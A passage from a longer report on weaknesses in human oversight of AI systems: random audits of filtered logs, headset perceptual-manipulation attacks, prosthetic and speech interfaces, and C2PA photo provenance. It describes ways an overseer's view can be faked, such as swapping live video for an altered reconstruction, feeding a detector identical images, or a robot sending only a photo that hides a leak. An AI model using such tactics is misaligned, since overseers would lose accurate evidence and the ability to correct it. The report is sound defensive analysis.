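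That study used much older captioning software, but people who read AI summaries may also explain away mismatches, as its participants did. An overseer who knows a project well may be especially good at inventing reasons why an odd report makes sense.

Blind users also have ways to check. The 26 whom Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* experimented with the software to learn where it failed, used touch and other senses, compared the answers of different devices, and chose when to involve a sighted person. Someone who wants to know whether a carton holds milk or juice, for example, can smell it without relying on the app. An overseer can similarly open a file that an agent says it created. But these checks start from a claim or a suspicion. If an app describes a kitchen and leaves out the pan on the floor, the description gives the user no reason to ask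 about the floor.

### Auditing what the filter discarded

One remedy is to check a random sample of what the AI did not show. People often check what it did show instead. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), for example, used a language model to search agent logs for failures and shortcuts, then checked a sample of the logs the model had flagged. This measures precision, the share of flagged logs that contain the problem, but not how many problems the model missed in the other logs.

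To estimate those, an auditor draws logs at random from the unflagged pile and reads them in full. Suppose the auditor reads 300 and finds nothing serious. If a fraction $p$ of the pile were serious, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

At $p=0.01$ the chance of a clean audit is 0.049, and at higher rates it is lower still. After a clean audit of 300 items, the auditor can therefore put the rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For $n$ clean draws the bound is roughly $3/n$. If the auditor finds one serious item in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

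The bound barely depends on the size of the pile, so 300 draws are as informative about ten million logs as about ten thousand. But the number of serious logs the auditor may have missed grows with the pile. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 10,000 logs, and 400 of those are serious. After a clean audit, up to about 95 serious logs could remain among the other 9,500, so the filter has caught at least 81 per cent of the serious logs. With ten million unflagged logs, up to about 100,000 serious ones could remain after the same clean audit.

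Reading 300 logs at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which is too much for most individual users but a small expense for a company. Based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the builders and deployers of AI agents should share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to each user. Builders and deployers are well suited to carrying out audits of this kind.

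Random audits work poorly for rare catastrophes. If one discarded item in 100,000 would be catastrophic, 300 draws have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, and showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 300,000 draws with no catastrophic items. Checking dangerous actions separately makes more sense. In the full collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a fixed pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. People could review all of these, although a fixed list will miss any dangerous command that nobody thought to include.

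The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every serious item in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a fraction $s$ of them, the bound becomes about $3/(ns)$, so an auditor who misses half can conclude only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. If the auditor reads AI summaries of the discarded logs, $s$ may be close to zero, because software that overlooked a problem in a log may well leave it out of the summary too. Even 300 clean results would then set no useful limit on the rate.

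An auditor must also draw the sample from a complete record, and the AI must not choose the sample or know in advance which items are in it. Random minutes of driving would hardly ever include a stopped school bus, so an auditor checking how driverless cars behave around school buses would have to sample encounters with them. Taking those encounters from the cars' own lists of detected buses would leave out every bus that a car failed to recognise. A school district's bus-tracking data would include those buses.

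## How easily can a headset change what its wearer takes to be real?

An overseer who distrusts recordings and summaries can inspect the scene in person. But if they look through a headset, a machine can still change what they see. How much it can change depends partly on how the headset is built.

### Clear glass and camera video

In a clear-glass headset, the wearer sees the surroundings through a transparent display. An optical combiner, which merges two sources of light, adds the computer's images to this view. *Transparency and Scission in Augmented Reality* explains that the background bleeds through the virtual content and distorts its colour and contrast.

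An ordinary display of this kind can add light but can't take any away. If a warning lamp sends 100 units of light to the eye and the display adds 50, the eye receives 150. No setting brings the total below 100, so the headset can't make the lamp look dark. It can still surround the lamp with glare or draw the wearer's attention elsewhere.

Pass-through headsets such as the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 block the direct view and show only processed camera video. Since the software sets every pixel, it can darken a lamp, hide a valve by drawing wall in its place, or replace one object with another. Even without tampering, the view differs a little from what the naked eye would see. The cameras usually sit a fixed distance apart, whatever the distance between the wearer's eyes, which may affect how close objects look.

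### Headsets in consequential work

The US Army is shelving 10,000 sets of its Integrated Visual Augmentation System goggles after spending nearly $2 billion, Seck (2026) reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*. But Anduril, a defence company that took over Microsoft's headset contract, plans to build successors with Meta, according to Bort (2025) in *Meta and Anduril work on mixed reality devices for the US military*.

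Another company, Rivet, wants soldiers to use its smart glasses to command an AI agent, which would then command robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). The soldier would be overseeing the agent, but if the agent also supplied what the glasses displayed, it would control part of the soldier's evidence about its conduct.

*Challenges and New Directions in Augmented Reality, Computer Security, and Neuroscience* (Baldassi, Kohno and colleagues, 2018) gives the civilian examples of a surgeon who sees a scan laid over the patient's body and a factory worker who sees assembly instructions on the part itself. Industrial companies already use such devices, and heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) notes that they draw their content from several data sources, any of which an attacker might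 compromise.

In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experts in security and headset design to invent attacks. One of their 36 scenarios is a direct attack on oversight. A headset shows an operator the path an industrial robot is about to take, and the attacker shifts the displayed path so that the operator misjudges where the robot will move.

### Slower reactions and missed messages

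Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested simpler manipulations on 21 people wearing a virtual reality headset with a camera attached to the front (*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks*, 2023). In one task, participants watched a red box on a real monitor and clicked a mouse when it turned green. They did this first with no virtual content, then with the headset sometimes drawing its own coloured box. The virtual box was partly transparent and slightly out of line with the real one, so the real one stayed visible.

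When a virtual green box appeared over a real red one, 15 of the 21 people clicked wrongly. Nobody had clicked on red in the earlier headset round. When a virtual red box appeared just as the real one turned green, 16 people reacted late, meaning more than two standard deviations slower than the group's earlier average. Even when the virtual box was green and matched the real one, 14 reacted late.

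The slowing persisted on trials with no virtual box. Participants were late on 33 of 84 such trials in the manipulated round, compared with 10 of 168 in the earlier one. A quarter of the 84 came before the first virtual box appeared, so the result may understate the effect. But everyone did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the slowing.

In another task, participants counted red playing cards that the headset displayed one after another. Meanwhile, the real monitor showed a message telling them to raise a hand immediately, which grew larger and eventually flashed. Only two people responded to the message in its first form, and 13 responded only after the cards had gone, including 10 of the 16 participants whom the researchers had told to stay aware of their surroundings. The cards gave no false information about the room, so an overlay can make an overseer miss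 a plain warning even if everything it displays is accurate.

Of the 20 participants with usable interviews, 14 at first thought the odd boxes and sounds were glitches. Some thought the boxes and sounds were there to help. Ten guessed that they might be a deliberate part of the study, and two worked out its full purpose, but the manipulations still affected these people. One participant noticed that a virtual green box had appeared in sync with the real one, so he decided to click whenever a virtual box appeared, and he clicked on the next one even though it was red.

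Most participants were young and technically trained, and some knew the researchers, so they had reason to assume good intentions. But people who wear headsets at work will also have seen real glitches, so they could easily mistake an attack for one.

### Replacing the whole view

People often miss changes that happen while they look elsewhere. Vasser, Kängsepp and Aru (2015), in *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality*, had participants search virtual rooms for an object that changed whenever it was out of view. They failed to find up to 25 per cent of the changes, and the average search in the laboratory took 27 seconds.

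*SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) used this weakness to replace everything the wearer saw. The system first builds a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings. While the wearer is looking at live camera video, the system switches to the reconstruction, manipulates it, and later switches back to the video. For example, it can turn the scene slightly more or less than the wearer's head turns, which virtual reality designers do to steer people as they walk.

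None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation. The researchers then told them that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the test, but the participants still could not detect the switch. A sample of 20 is too small to prove that nobody can detect it. If 14 per cent of people could, about one in 20 groups of this size would still include none of them.

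Losing the live view matters for an overseer even if the reconstruction is accurate. If the software scanned the room ten minutes ago, a leak that began five minutes ago won't appear unless something adds it. The overseer would in effect be walking around inside an old recording while believing it was live.

### Four tasks on an Apple Vision Pro

Wang and colleagues then tested whether people could tell which individual objects were real. They told 26 participants that they were evaluating helpful headset applications. Each application did help with a task, but it also drew deceptive objects.

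| Task | Deceptive content | Headline result | A stricter or broader count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Copies of real blocks, which started an advert on contact | 100% touched a copy | 85% mistook a copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers, fruit and pens that disguised three containers | 85% gave up on using the bin | People gave up in 59% of cases across all three containers |
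| Choosing between identical goods | Attractive or unpleasant logos, pictures and slogans | The overlays influenced 85–88% of choices | 73% favoured the T-shirt logo meant to attract them |
| Walking between tables | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | 88% walked around at least one | 12% thought an obstacle was real |

The headline range of 85 to 100 per cent combines different measures. The 100 per cent includes four people who touched a virtual block only out of curiosity or to check it. The figure for desk tidying comes from the most effective of three disguises. Only 27 per cent gave up on the file tray, because most people worked out that there was a container under the fruit. In the shopping task, the attack counted as successful if the overlay drove a choice in either direction.

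The study had no control group. The researchers assumed that without overlays nobody would have given up on a visible bin or taken a detour on a clear path, which is reasonable. They also assumed that people would have split about evenly between identical products, which is less convincing because one product in each pair cost more. Most shoppers would presumably have chosen the cheaper one, so the attractive overlays on the more expensive products may have had a larger effect than the comparison suggests. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and the participants all came from a university mailing list, with an average age of 26.

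### Acting on objects known to be false

Of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle, 20 knew that it was virtual. Some avoided it out of habit or because a detour took little effort. One worried, sensibly, that it "might be hiding something real underneath". If tripping is 200 times as bad as taking two extra steps, the detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above 0.5 per cent, so even a person who is 99 per cent sure that the floor is clear should walk around.

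Someone who controls the overlay can therefore steer a careful person without deceiving them. An overseer who sees virtual smoke above a machine could have good reason to stop it even if they think the smoke is probably fake, just as they could with a robot after seeing a suspect clip of it hitting a worker.

Recognising a fake can also lead people to dismiss something real. Eleven participants could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they assumed the whole flowerpot was virtual too and never considered that a real object might be beneath it. In one of the expert scenarios, an attacker adds virtual flames to a burning building, and the wearer dismisses the real flames too.

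In the shopping task, many people knew that the logos and patterns were virtual but still let them influence their choice. One said, "Even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost". Another participant confirmed that the fruit on the file tray was virtual but continued to see the tray as a fruit basket. An overlay labelled as false may therefore still influence how an overseer judges the scene.

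No participant initially attributed anything odd to an attack. When adverts started playing, for instance, seven people blamed a bug and another seven thought the adverts were part of the experiment. Several had never considered that a headset could be attacked. As in Cheng and colleagues' study, the setting encouraged innocent explanations, because the participants believed they were testing applications.

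A headset can be smooth to use while showing its wearer a false view. Participants rated the shopping and walking applications at about 80 out of 100 for usability and the other two at about 70. The adverts and disguised containers interrupted people's work, whereas a logo on a shirt or a box in a corridor fitted what they expected to see.

Touch was more reliable than sight. Participants looked for odd shadows, edges and colours, but the camera video made real objects look slightly unreal as well. But touch is of limited use to many overseers, because they can't safely touch a moving robot or a live cable. An attacker may also want the wearer to touch something, as with the virtual blocks.

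People noticed differences mainly when they looked for them, and one participant found that suspecting everything soon became tiring. Cheng and colleagues' participants also became slower after encountering manipulated content. An organisation would probably do better to require a specific check before a few dangerous actions than to tell its overseers to distrust everything they see.

### A different overlay for each wearer

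Rosenberg (2026) argues in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* that AI will make such manipulation more powerful by tailoring it. An AI system with access to a headset's cameras and microphones could generate content to suit who the wearer is, where they are and what they are doing. In one of his examples, a sports fan sees a passer-by wearing their team's jersey, which advertises a nearby bar. Other people on the same street might see different adverts. A virtual salesperson could also adjust its pitch as the customer talks.

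On this account, virtual objects seem real when sight, sound, touch and movement agree, even if the graphics are imperfect. In early research that Rosenberg describes, a delay of only 70 milliseconds between the senses could break the illusion. AI that adapts an overlay as the scene changes could remove some of these inconsistencies.

In *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023) expect headsets to alter what people see to serve governments and wearers' own preferences as well as advertisers, for example by reinforcing wearers' political leanings. They propose new rights over who may alter a person's perception and which parts of reality they may alter.

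Rosenberg's argument is a forecast. Wang and colleagues prepared their deceptive objects in advance, and Cheng and colleagues followed a fixed script, so neither experiment shows how much personalisation would add. But personalisation would cause problems for oversight even if it made each overlay no more persuasive. Two overseers standing side by side could see different scenes without knowing it unless they compared details. Software that learned which displays led a particular overseer to approve would also have the same incentive as a chatbot trained on approval.

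### Defences inside the headset

Wang and colleagues, like most researchers who propose defences, assume that the attacker controls one application and that the headset's operating system is trustworthy. An operating system that was itself at fault would control both the picture and most of the tools for checking it.

A trustworthy operating system can *limit what applications may draw*. Arya, a research system from 2017, recognises certain important objects, such as road signs, and stops virtual content from covering them. Wang and colleagues point out that these rules govern where an object appears but not what it means, so a virtual box in a corridor may break no rule. They also discuss narrower permissions that would let each application change only certain objects. Neither measure helps if the operating system itself creates the false picture, because it also enforces the rules.

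*Origin marks* would show which objects an application had added. Rosenberg wants promotional objects to glow or shimmer, and Wang and colleagues suggest visible boundaries at work and fewer marks in games. Marks could also help people remember afterwards which objects were real. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which participants misremembered virtual objects as real almost 20 per cent of the time, which matters if an overseer has to write an incident report from memory. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) proposes a method for testing whether visual cues reduce such errors.

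But most of the people who walked around virtual obstacles already knew the obstacles were virtual, so marking them would have added no information. Marking additions also doesn't reveal removals, since no object is left to mark. And a faulty operating system could leave its own additions unmarked, which would make them look more trustworthy than if marks did not exist.

Cheng and colleagues propose an "escape to reality", a control that hides all overlays. This works well against a bad application if the operating system handles the command and the application can't block it. On a headset with clear lenses, it can work even against a faulty operating system if a physical switch cuts power to the display. On a pass-through headset, the wearer still sees video processed by the system after using the control. A system like SwitchAR could respond by hiding every visible label while continuing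 to show the reconstruction.

*AI detectors* look for altered scenes. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) presents VIM-Sense, a detector that compares the raw camera image with what the wearer sees. It extracts the text from both images and uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to assess whether the overlay could mislead somebody. It correctly classified about 89 per cent of 452 test video pairs, which included alterations such as an exit number changed from 3 to 8. It missed 26 of 241 attacks and raised false alarms on 24 of 211 harmless overlays.

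If 1 per cent of overlays in ordinary use were attacks, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. An overlay that raised no alarm would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of being an attack. The balance between missed attacks and false alarms also depends on the model's instructions. When Xiu and Gorlatova told the model that users were easy to fool, it missed only 13 attacks but raised 125 false alarms.

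VIM-Sense took about seven seconds to respond, by which time a wearer could have grasped a false block or walked past a false sign. It used GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may be faster and more accurate. But Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, tested 11 models on 312 headset videos and still found it hard to combine accuracy with speed. The models were given only the finished view and checked it for virtual items that contradicted each other, such as a left-pointing arrow beside text directing the wearer right, so they would miss a false scene with no contradictions.

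A faulty operating system could defeat both detectors. It could send VIM-Sense the altered picture as both the raw image and the wearer's view, so the comparison would show no difference. Running the detector on another computer wouldn't help if both images came from the headset. The 2026 benchmark explicitly assumes that the cameras, the operating system and the software that blends the images are trustworthy.

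The most dependable check on a pass-through headset is to take it off, although this has limits too. Baldassi and colleagues warn that an attacker could gradually shift the colours on a display until the wearer's colour perception adapted, and some visual after-effects last for hours or longer. The wearer also has to compare the bare view with a memory of the headset's view, and people often miss changes between one look and the next. It would help to decide beforehand what to compare, such as a gauge reading, and to write down what the headset showed before lifting it. Someone with a neural implant couldn't simply take it off to check.

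## What would neural interfaces change?

Neural interfaces exchange signals with the nervous system. Some write to it, such as an implant that stimulates the retina so that a blind person sees patterns of light. Others read from it, such as a computer that turns brain signals into speech. An interface that writes could alter what an overseer perceives, and one that reads could alter the overseer's answer.

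### Devices that write

Cochlear implants are the most common devices of this kind, with more than a million implanted. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the hearing nerve. In one widely used scheme, the processor repeatedly picks the strongest bands, often about 8 out of 22, and drops the rest. Many users follow speech well in a quiet room but struggle with noise and music.

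Visual implants are much less developed. PRIMA, from the American company Science Corporation, is for people who have lost central vision to age-related macular degeneration. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested it in 38 people. Of the 32 they could assess after a year, 26 had gained at least ten letters on an eye chart, and 27 could read letters, numbers or words at home. The implant's own sharpness averaged 20/417, meaning patients saw at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 417, but they could read smaller print by zooming in. A questionnaire about daily life showed no clear change.

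In a company announcement, Science Corp. (2026) reported that 14 of the 18 patients assessed three years after receiving its PRIMA vision implant had gained at least 15 letters. This figure excludes 20 of the original 38 patients, who may have done worse. Stan (2026) reports in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* that PRIMA is on sale in Europe and the UK, and that the company has raised $400 million to expand there and prepare an American launch.

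Cortical implants bypass the eye and stimulate the brain's visual area. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that a third person had received one called the ICVP, which has 544 electrodes. Its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The implant doesn't let people read or recognise faces, and it doesn't replace a cane. Nobody has yet received Neuralink's cortical device, Blindsight, but Elon Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human implant was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

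### From camera to nerve cells

A camera on the PRIMA glasses films the scene, and a pocket computer adjusts the zoom, brightness and contrast. A projector in the glasses then shines the processed picture onto the implant in infrared light, which the wearer can't see. Each of the implant's 378 pixels converts the light into pulses of current that stimulate surviving cells in the retina, and longer pulses look brighter. The signal then travels along the optic nerve to the brain as usual.

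The implant conveys very little of the scene. Studies of similar implants suggest that each pixel can show about eight distinguishable shades of grey, or 3 bits. At that rate, a 378-pixel picture holds at most 378 × 3 = 1,134 bits, about as much as 140 characters of plain text. Software therefore has to select which features of the scene to show.

The Argus II, an older retinal implant with more than 350 users, filters out almost nothing in the scene. It reduces the camera image to 60 points and sets each electrode according to the brightness at its point. A ceiling light, its reflection on the floor and a white door can all produce similar flashes, and the user can't tell whether a large flash comes from something big, bright or close.

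### Choosing what to show

Even a simple filter can help a lot. Sadeghi, Kartha and colleagues (2024), in *Benefits of thermal and distance-filtered imaging for wayfinding with prosthetic vision*, asked four Argus II users to walk down a hallway with three obstacles. They detected and avoided 10 per cent of the obstacles with ordinary video and 88 per cent with a filter that hid everything more than two metres away. A heat-sensitive camera also raised their success rate at finding a person from 55 to 99 per cent.

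These filters leave out a lot, but they follow rules that a user can learn. When the distance filter shows nothing, the user knows that the cameras detected nothing within two metres. AI systems that select objects by type or importance are harder to interpret, because a dark patch could mean that the space is empty, or that the software failed to recognise an object there, or that it recognised the object but ranked it too low to show.

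Most tests of AI selection use sighted people in a virtual reality headset that imitates an implant. Kasowski, Varshney and Beyeler (2025), in *Static or Temporal?*, had 18 people cross a virtual town square. Compared with showing every outline, showing only bicycles, pedestrians and structural edges reduced collisions by 21 per cent, and showing these three groups in turn reduced them by 26 per cent. Neither method significantly reduced collisions with moving obstacles. The researchers chose the groups with advice from a blind consultant and a mobility specialist. These groups suit walking, but someone supervising a robot arm would need a different list.

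A stricter selection did worse in *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (Abdellatif, Elsharkawy and colleagues, 2026). Twelve sighted people walked through virtual streets. They saw either all the outlines or only simple shapes for the nearest one or three objects.

| What the display showed | Mean collisions per trial | Median | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
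| All outlines | 1.96 | 0 | 14 |
| Nearest object only | 4.39 | 2 | 9 |
| Nearest three objects | 3.60 | 1.5 | 4 |

One trial with 35 collisions inflates the collision figure for the nearest-object display, and neither selective display differed significantly from the outlines. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the system improves users' independence. The software also drew a ball in the picture to mark the safest path. On such a coarse display, a user could easily mistake the ball for a real object.

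Someone also has to define what counts as important. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Visual Prioritization for Retinal Prostheses via Context-Aware Object Ranking*, trained a model to rank the objects in a photograph by importance. One member of the research team labelled the most important object in each of 300 images, and the model agreed with that person's choice about 90 per cent of the time. In a separate test, 15 sighted viewers correctly identified about 86 per cent of the objects the model displayed. Neither figure measures how often a blind user would have needed an object the model left out.

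Software can also redraw what it shows. PRIMA users have trouble seeing faces, so Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues used a face-tracking model to find the eyebrows, irises and lips, then drew them thicker and darker and adjusted the contrast (*Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*, 2026). In a simulation with 16 sighted people, recognition of emotions rose from 25.5 per cent, about chance, to 48.4 per cent. Patients have not tried it, but they could receive it as a software update. If the model misplaced the corners of a mouth, the wearer might see a smile that wasn't there.

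Giving the user more control may reduce the problem. In *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), the user's gaze steers the selection. (Phosphenes are the spots of light that electrical stimulation produces.) A user who suspects that something is missing can look towards it, but the software still has to recognise what is there.

### Devices that read

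Movement decoders let paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm by attempting or imagining a movement. Speech decoders let them produce words by attempting or imagining speech. The best-documented user is a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he works full time and used a decoder from the University of California, Davis, independently every day for two years, with 99 per cent accuracy. A person in his position could already be overseeing an AI system through a decoder.

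If 99 per cent refers to words, and errors are independent, about 10 per cent of ten-word sentences contain a mistake. Other systems make more errors. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes the team's November 2026 announcement that a woman with ALS could communicate in Mandarin at about 80 characters a minute with over 95 per cent accuracy. At exactly 95 per cent, about 40 per cent of ten-character sentences would contain an error. The usual Mandarin word for "not" is a single character, so one error can reverse an instruction.

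Speech decoders that produce text typically estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, then use a language model to find the likeliest words. This corrects many errors, but it can work against an overseer who rarely says no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer approves 95 per cent of an AI agent's requests, and that the brain signal alone points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. When the signal points to "reject", the decoder combines the two:

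$$\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=4.75$$

The decoder therefore chooses "approve" even when the signal points to "reject". It would be right 95 per cent of the time, more often than if it used the signal alone, but it would never pass on a rejection. An overall accuracy figure would hide this failure. A safer design would ignore past habits when decoding approvals and ask the overseer to repeat the decision when the signal is weak.

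A text decoder can also let users check its output by displaying each sentence and sending it only if they accept it. This works best if they confirm through a separate channel, such as an eye tracker, because the same decoder might misread the confirmation too. The user must also be able to trust the screen, a problem shared by anyone who approves actions through a computer.

Decoders that synthesise a voice directly leave less time to check the output. The UC Davis team has reduced the delay to 10 milliseconds, and reanalysis of its data raised word intelligibility to 94 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). This makes conversation much more natural, but listeners hear a mistake as soon as the speaker does. The speaker can correct it, as in ordinary speech, unless a machine has already acted on it. Slower text with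 a separate confirmation is therefore better for approving irreversible actions.

### How an implant differs from a headset

The implant stays in the body, and the ICVP procedure is permanent. But current visual implants depend on external equipment, so users can usually stop the picture by removing the glasses or cutting the power. They can't, however, compare it with a natural view of the same thing. A headset wearer who suspects that a displayed valve is false can lift the headset and look, but an ICVP user who switches the system off sees nothing. PRIMA users fall in between, because the clear glasses leave their natural peripheral vision intact.

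Neural interfaces also change calibration, because engineers can measure the current from an electrode, but only the user knows what it makes them see. With a cortical implant, engineers have to ask the user where each spot of light appears and build a map from the answers. If the map is wrong, or the perceived positions drift, no instrument outside the person's head will show it directly. Tests with known answers help. Holz and colleagues, for instance, displayed rings with a gap and checked whether patients could say where the gap was. Such a test can show that the user distinguishes the patterns correctly, but not that later software will send the right pattern for a real scene.

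Decoders need calibration too. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls the need to collect data from each patient a major barrier to wider use. The computer usually learns from sentences the person tries to say on request. If it later learns from decoded sentences the person has accepted, an error the person overlooks could enter the training data.

### What remains outside the implant

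A neural interface that gives a false picture to one sense leaves the others intact. In *Current Assistive Devices Usage and Recommendations for a Future Artificial Vision Prosthesis*, a survey of people with inherited retinal disease, most of those with very low vision relied on a sighted guide and a cane. Users of the Argus II retinal implant also depend on canes, guide dogs and other people to get around. A person who already checks a prosthetic picture by touch may be harder to fool than a sighted person in a headset who has never needed to. That habit is less help to someone supervising a distant machine, who can't touch it and may have to rely on a colleague.

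Other people can also inspect an implant's input, which is impossible with a natural eye. During the hallway test, Sadeghi and colleagues used a display to watch what triggered each stimulation. A complete record of eight hours of input to PRIMA's 378 pixels would take up about 163 megabytes without compression. The projector shows 30 pictures a second, and its 14 brightness levels fit in 4 bits per pixel. An investigator could compare this record with the original camera video to see what the software removed or added. But a separate device would have to make both recordings, because faulty software could also write a false log. Even an accurate log would show only what reached the implant, which may differ from what the person saw.

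### What the law protects

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought, and it opposes the use of neurotechnology to manipulate people. A deliberately falsified picture would violate these principles, but the recommendation is not binding.

National laws mostly concern information read from the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Privacy rules like these don't help much against false input, because an attacker can send a false picture to an implant without collecting any neural data.

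The EU's AI Act comes closer because Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban could cover an attacker who hides a hazard from an implant user, but probably not a program that omits the hazard by mistake. EU medical device law covers part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to show that their products are safe and perform as intended, and to protect them against unauthorised access. None of these laws expressly gives users a right to know what the software left out.

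### Full sensory replacement

A system that replaced everything a person sees, hears and feels would remove most of the checks described above. A colleague could still notice the deception, but the overseer would hear the colleague's warning through the same system. This is speculation. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, while the latest ICVP recipient has 544 electrodes, which convey only crude vision. Surgery is another obstacle, since half of the people in the PRIMA trial had at least one serious adverse event. Most of these events resolved within two months, but a person with healthy eyes has little reason to take such a risk.

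## What can provenance prove about a recording?

An investigator can use camera video to check what a headset or implant showed only if the video is genuine, which people often can't tell by looking. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a media file came from and how it was changed. The leading provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded and Sony now co-chairs.

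### One photograph, from camera to checker

Suppose a maintenance robot reports that it has replaced a cracked valve, and the overseer asks for a photograph. The robot's camera takes one and computes its *hash*, a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 calculation produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If someone recomputes the hash next month and gets the same number, the picture is almost certainly unchanged.

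The camera then writes a manifest containing the hash and statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the time and whether AI was involved. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can make it. A certificate from a recognised issuer links the public key to a named company or product.

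Next, somebody crops and brightens the photograph. Its hash changes, so the camera's manifest no longer matches the file. An editing program that follows the standard writes a second manifest with the new hash and a list of the edits, and signs it with its own key. The first manifest stays in the file because, under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, each change adds to the history without replacing it.

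The overseer's software then checks three things:

- The signature matches the manifest.
- The signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.
- The hash of the file matches the hash in the latest manifest.

If a forger alters the picture, it fails the hash check. Changing the hash in the manifest to match makes the signature invalid, and signing the manifest again with a key the forger made fails the trust check. To pass all three checks, the forger needs a trusted key or a trusted device that will sign something it shouldn't.

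Editing adds a weakness because an overseer who has only the cropped picture can't recompute the hash of the original. They have to trust the editing program's record that cropping and brightening were the only changes. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA on these grounds, arguing that viewers can miss a failure anywhere in the chain of edits.

### What a valid result leaves open

A valid result proves that somebody with access to a trusted key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid result does not make the content true. The caption on the valve photograph could name the wrong valve. The robot could also have taken twenty signed photographs and sent the only one that doesn't show the leak.

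Photographing a screen shows the limits of provenance. If the robot points its camera at a monitor displaying an AI-generated picture of a new valve, the signature, certificate and hash are all correct. The statement "captured with a camera" is also true, because the camera captured what was in front of it.

A signature is much weaker evidence that a photograph is genuine if forgers can get one by photographing a fake on a screen, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography. In a hypothetical workplace, 10 per cent of photographs are fake and 90 per cent of the genuine ones carry a valid signature. If forgers get signatures on only 1 in 100 fakes, a signed photograph has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being fake. If they get signatures on half their fakes by photographing screens, the chance rises to 5.8 per cent.

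Some cameras can now check whether they are photographing a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth information to verify that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a display. It supports only still images. A depth check would not reveal that a robot had photographed a different valve of the same type.

Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, can help with the separate problem of old photographs. The phone signs the sensor's data at the moment of capture. If the user wants a verified picture, Apple's servers turn this data into a viewable image and sign the result. According to Apple's explanation, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone collects a signed time stamp about every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the photograph, so the picture must have been taken between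 the two. An overseer could rule out a picture taken before the valve cracked, provided the phone had been online recently enough.

The time stamps don't show what was in front of the lens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that when Apple published the design, developers raised the problem that someone could photograph a screen. An overseer could ask for a random number to be written beside the valve, but an image generator can add one in seconds.

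Schneier (2026) notes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the result doesn't identify the particular phone or photographer. Apple chose this to protect people such as photographers in conflict zones. But an overseer may need to know which robot took the picture.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and some social media sites delete it when a user uploads a picture. Two other methods can still work when the manifest is gone.

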